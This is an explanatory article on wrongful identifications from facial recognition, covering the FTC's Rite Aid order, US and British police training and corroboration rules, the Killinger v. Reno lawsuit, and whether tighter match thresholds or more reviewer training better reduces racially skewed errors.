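One photograph set off more than 900 alerts in five days, in over 130 stores from New York to Seattle. Each store received about seven on average, so an employee might reasonably have thought that a shoplifter kept coming back. No training would have corrected this mistake, because only someone who could see the alerts from every store could tell that they were absurd. Another photograph, uploaded in the Bronx in May 2020, produced over 1,000 alerts in the following months, 99% of them in the Los Angeles area. Removing that photograph would have stopped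 these alerts, which made up nearly 5% of all alerts in the system over that period.

The complaint alleges separate failures in testing and image quality. Rite Aid asked neither of its suppliers for evidence of accuracy, and the first had expressly refused to guarantee any. One supplier warned that an enrolment without a good photograph "is not useful". Rite Aid adopted image standards, but the FTC alleges that it regularly used blurry pictures taken in poor light. It kept no accurate record of what happened after alerts, so it could not tell staff how often alerts were false.

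The settlement order, as the FTC announced it, banned Rite Aid from using face recognition for security or surveillance for five years. For any automated biometric security system it used in the future, the company would have to:

- have solid proof of accuracy before deploying it
- run a monitoring programme with appropriate training, testing and evaluation
- shut it down if there was reason to believe that its inaccuracies contributed to a risk of harm
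- give written notice to people it added to the system or acted against
- investigate complaints and answer them in writing

The order binds only Rite Aid, but the FTC told other companies to take note. Unlike Article 4 of the AI Act, the order links training to proof that the system works, which matters because an employee can't learn the limits of a system that nobody has tested.

### When is a match corroborated?

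American police have a simpler rule to learn: a match is a lead, and an arrest needs other evidence. In a 2017 template policy, the US Department of Justice called face recognition results advisory and said they don't establish probable cause.

Detroit police arrested Robert Williams after face recognition returned his driving licence photograph as a likely match for a watch thief. Thubron, in *Grandmother spent six months in jail after AI facial recognition misidentified her*, reports that the city paid Williams $300,000 and stopped making arrests based only on face recognition. The 2024 settlement also requires training on the technology's risks. It bars police from arresting someone just because a witness picked them from a photo line-up that followed directly from a face recognition search, since the search may have put a lookalike in the line-up.

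The case of Angela Lipps shows why "other evidence" needs a definition. Police in Fargo, North Dakota, ran video of a woman committing bank fraud through recognition software, which led them to Lipps, in Tennessee. According to Thubron, an investigator then compared the video with Lipps's driving licence and social media pictures and concluded that her features, build and hairstyle matched. US Marshals arrested her in July 2025, and she stayed in jail until Christmas Eve. Bank records showed she had been in Tennessee, more than 1,200 miles away, at the time of the fraud.

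The investigator may well have thought he had checked the match, but he had only looked at more photographs of the same face. A course that tells investigators to "corroborate" a match should spell out that this doesn't count and have them practise finding evidence that does.

A written rule doesn't guarantee that anyone follows it. On 6 November 2026, federal judge S. Chad Meredith let a wrongful-arrest suit proceed against a detective in Florence, Kentucky. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), he held that the Constitution forbids an arrest based only on an "uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also denied the detective qualified immunity, which shields officials from damages unless they broke clearly established law.

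The plaintiff, Alain Vizcay Osorio, went to jail over a fraudulent cheque, and prosecutors dropped the case after he showed he hadn't been at the bank. He alleges in his complaint that the department's policy already treated matches only as leads. If so, the department had the right rule and the detective ignored it or didn't know it. The judge has not decided which, because at this stage a court assumes the facts alleged in the complaint are true.

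### What British investigators know

No comprehensive statute governs police face recognition in Britain, so forces depend on guidance and training. In a November 2026 report, HMICFRS found that investigators did not always get the training they needed to understand what retrospective search can and cannot do. Some less experienced investigators did not understand that they had to corroborate a possible match.

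LBC quotes the report as saying that some investigators "didn't know that RFR [retrospective facial recognition] results were intelligence rather than evidence". Intelligence guides an investigation, while evidence can help prove a case. Experienced investigators generally understood the difference. Inspectors also found a small number of cases in which officers relied too heavily on the technology and took inappropriate action.

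The gap is partly due to who gets trained. Biometric Update reports that most of the guidance and courses are for the people who run searches of the Police National Database. They pass a candidate to an investigator, who decides whether to act on it. Less experienced investigators are also more likely to request a search, so the officers who least understand the results are among those who request them most.

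HMICFRS did not say in its announcement how many investigators misunderstood their results. *Police user insights on retrospective facial recognition*, a Home Office survey published at the same time, covers 779 users of the national database. According to Biometric Update, nearly two-thirds of them couldn't recall any face recognition training in the past year. A match doesn't meet the legal requirement for evidence of identification, but about a third of the users were wrong or unsure when asked whether it does.

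The 779 respondents were 13% of about 6,000 eligible users. If the Home Office had picked them at random, the two-thirds figure would be accurate to within about three percentage points. But officers who answer a survey are seldom a random sample. The share of all eligible users without training could in theory be anywhere from about 9%, if everyone else had received it, to about 96%, if nobody else had. The range is wide because 87% of eligible users didn't answer, though neither extreme is plausible. Officers with an interest in the technology may have been more willing to respond, in which case knowledge among all users is probably worse than among the respondents.

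The group that recalled no training includes any officer who took a course 18 months ago or has forgotten one from last spring. The "wrong or unsure" category also combines two groups that may behave differently, since an unsure officer may ask a colleague and a mistaken one has no reason to.

A third of the database users in the survey didn't know the legal status of a match. This is more damning than a low score on a test of error rates would be, because the legal status takes only one sentence to teach. Most of the training exists for database users, so investigators who only receive the results may know less.

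Data protection auditors found similar weaknesses. The ICO's *Facial recognition in policing* describes inconsistent compliance across five audits and says that significant improvements are still needed. These include training staff and making sure they understand their roles, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*. Greater Manchester Police had no policy or defined roles for using the national database, according to Biometric Update. Without defined roles, the person who runs the search and the investigator can each assume that the other is responsible for checking the match.

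HMICFRS recommends that every force have a policy by the middle of 2027. It also recommends that the College of Policing, which sets professional standards, review the training of database users and add guidance on face recognition to the national courses for investigators. Under the recommendations, mandatory training would be introduced with the new national system, by December 2027. For the next year, investigators will still receive results from the current system with whatever training their own force provides.

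### Killinger v. Reno

A lawsuit in Nevada may decide whether an American city has to pay when it fails to teach officers about face recognition. In *Complaint*, Jason Killinger's lawyer, Terri Keyser-Cooper (2025), gives Killinger's account of his arrest and quotes the officer's body camera recording.

Killinger, a lorry driver, was a regular customer at the Peppermill Casino in Reno. In the early hours of 17 September 2023, the casino's software identified him as M.E., a man barred months earlier for sleeping on the premises. A guard greeted him as "Mike", looked at his driving licence, apologised and backed off, but moments later other guards handcuffed him.

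When Officer Richard Jager arrived, the guards told him that the software had given a 100% match. The details he had of both men's licences showed that M.E. was five years older and 50 pounds lighter than the other man, and that their heights, eye colours, addresses and signatures all differed. A records check showed that both licences were valid and that neither man had been arrested before. Jager told his supervisor he suspected that one man had two identities and a contact at the licensing office.

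Jager's recorded words suggest that he considered whether the software might be wrong, although the complaint claims this never dawned on him. He told the supervisor that Killinger might be who he said he was, but that he doubted it "because their software is pretty cool". Trust in the software was therefore one of his reasons for rejecting the right explanation. The other was that he thought Killinger was acting suspiciously.

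The supervisor told Jager to arrest the man and have the jail check his fingerprints, which proved that he was Killinger. Killinger says in his lawsuit that he spent about 11 hours in custody, four of them in handcuffs, according to IBTimes UK's *Innocent Man Sues City After AI Misidentification Leads to Arrest*. The city's lawyers say that Jager followed protocol, because he couldn't establish who Killinger was and a fingerprint check would settle it.

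Witnesses disagree about how often the casino's alerts were false. Its security director testified that the false positive rate was around 10%, but a former guard swore that it was closer to 50% and that employees joked about it, according to Biometric Update's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*. The guard also described up to a dozen false alerts a day with a similarity score of 100%, sometimes for people who looked nothing like the person on the list. He said he had received minimal training.

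If a dozen false alerts were 10% of a day's total, the casino had 120 alerts that day, 108 of them for banned people who had come back, but if they were half the total, it had only 24. The casino's alert log for a few busy days would show which of the two estimates is more accurate. The witnesses may also be describing different periods, or the director may have divided the errors by something other than the number of alerts.

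The difference hardly matters for Jager's decision. On the director's figure, the odds are 9 to 1 that an alert is correct. Suppose, to invent a figure, that one barred person in 1,000 carries a valid licence with his own photograph and somebody else's name, while nearly every innocent customer carries a valid licence in his own name. The licence then changes the odds to 9 to 1,000, so the chance that the man is M.E. is under 1%. On the guard's figure it is 0.1%. Even if one barred person in 20 carried such a licence, the chance would be only 31% on the director's figure. Jager could have reached the right answer without knowing the error rate, provided he knew that the software sometimes matched the wrong person.

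The officer who arrested Killinger testified that he had received no training on face recognition and arrests, and he apologised to Killinger, according to This Is Reno's *AI facial-recognition lawsuit* (2026). Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* reports that he had made possibly hundreds of similar arrests, and that in January 2026 he accepted that the match needed corroboration and had none. Reno police held a training session on this point in September 2025, about two months after Killinger sued.

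In 2026 Judge Miranda Du allowed Killinger to add the city as a defendant. His amended complaint alleges that a lack of training led to thousands of unlawful arrests. A count of arrests that began with a casino alert wouldn't show how many lacked other evidence.

A US city isn't automatically liable when one of its officers breaks the law. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *City of Canton v. Harris* (1989), poor training makes a city liable only if it amounts to deliberate indifference to people's rights and causes the violation. *Civil liberties groups join lawsuit over Reno PD reliance on third-party LFR* (Burt, 2026) reports that the ACLU and the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, backed Killinger's case in September 2026. Their brief argues that the lack of training makes the city liable. In October, Killinger's lawyers asked Du to hold the city liable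 without a trial.

They argue that the city was indifferent because officers regularly made such arrests while the limits of face recognition were widely known. City filings described the casino's software as so reliable that officers asked the casino to help identify suspects, which suggests that the department knew how much its officers used it. Causation is more open to argument, because the city can say that any officer holding Killinger's licence should have doubted the match, even without training. But Jager did have doubts, and he rang a supervisor, who told him to go ahead.

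A policing expert retained by Killinger's side argues that the arrest would have violated Nevada law even if Killinger had been M.E. If the expert is right, a course on false matches would not have been enough, because Reno's officers also needed to learn when a trespass justifies taking someone to jail. Du had not ruled on the motion when Biometric Update described it, and the casino had already settled.

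The groups' brief is right that different algorithms may return "very different measures of similarity", because suppliers use different scales. Biometric Update disputes this, saying that tests show large differences only for relatively inaccurate algorithms. That is a fair point about which faces the best algorithms match, but not about the numbers operators see on the screen.

### Who or what is to blame?

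Organisations that run these systems often attribute wrongful arrests to users. The Pinellas sheriff's office answered Robert Dillon's lawsuit by saying that officers must investigate independently. In Britain, the Home Office and police chiefs told the ICO that they were addressing bias in the national database partly through more staff training, Biometric Update reports.

Several cases support them. Lipps's bank records, Richardson's time cards and Killinger's licence were all available before or soon after the arrest, and an officer who had taken this evidence seriously would have let the person go whatever the software's error rate. A stricter threshold wouldn't have spared Killinger if the score really was 100%, because any threshold that still produces alerts lets through the maximum score.

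Big Brother Watch rejects this as a complete explanation. Its lawyer Jasleen Chaggar objects to both the algorithm's "biased settings" and the lack of safeguards. The National Physical Laboratory's figures for the British database allow a rough comparison of the two remedies. Suppose police run 1,000 searches for Black women and 1,000 for White women, none of whom are in the gallery. The shares of matches that reviewers accept are invented for this example.

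| Threshold and reviewers | Errors accepted, Black women | Errors accepted, White women |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80, reviewers accept 20% of false candidates | 20 | 0.2 |
| 0.80, better-trained reviewers accept 10% | 10 | 0.1 |
| 0.85, reviewers accept 20% | 2.4 | about 0 |
| 0.85, reviewers accept 40% because the remaining lookalikes are closer | 4.8 | about 0 |

If training halves the errors, Black women still face about 100 times as many as White women, because both numbers fall in proportion. Raising the threshold by 0.05 removes more errors than the training does, even if reviewers then do twice as badly on those that remain. It also loses some true matches, 1.6 percentage points in the laboratory's test and probably many more with CCTV stills. Police chiefs may have good reasons not to accept that loss, but more training for reviewers is not a substitute for raising the threshold.

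Independent evidence does more than either remedy. If investigators insisted on it before every arrest, most of the 20 false candidates in the first row would only take up some police time and perhaps lead to an awkward conversation. But this safeguard depends on every investigator remembering it in every case, and the British survey suggests that many don't know the rule. A threshold applies to every search, including those by officers who haven't taken the course.

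People who blame users also overlook those who give the users orders. Rite Aid told employees to approach the customers its system flagged. The former Peppermill guard testified that guards there were under constant pressure to make arrests from alerts. After the casino case collapsed, a Reno detective, Monique Sheahan, watched footage of the real M.E., saw that he was a different man and concluded that the arrest was wrongful. Biometric Update reports that, according to court records, she was ordered not to write a report saying so. If a department suppresses such a finding, it can't use the case to teach its other officers.

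Training plans also tend to leave out supervisors. In Reno, the sergeant may have needed the training more than Jager did. Jager was new to the job, thought the case was "super weird" and asked someone senior, as a cautious officer should. The sergeant could have told him to look at the rest of the man's documents.
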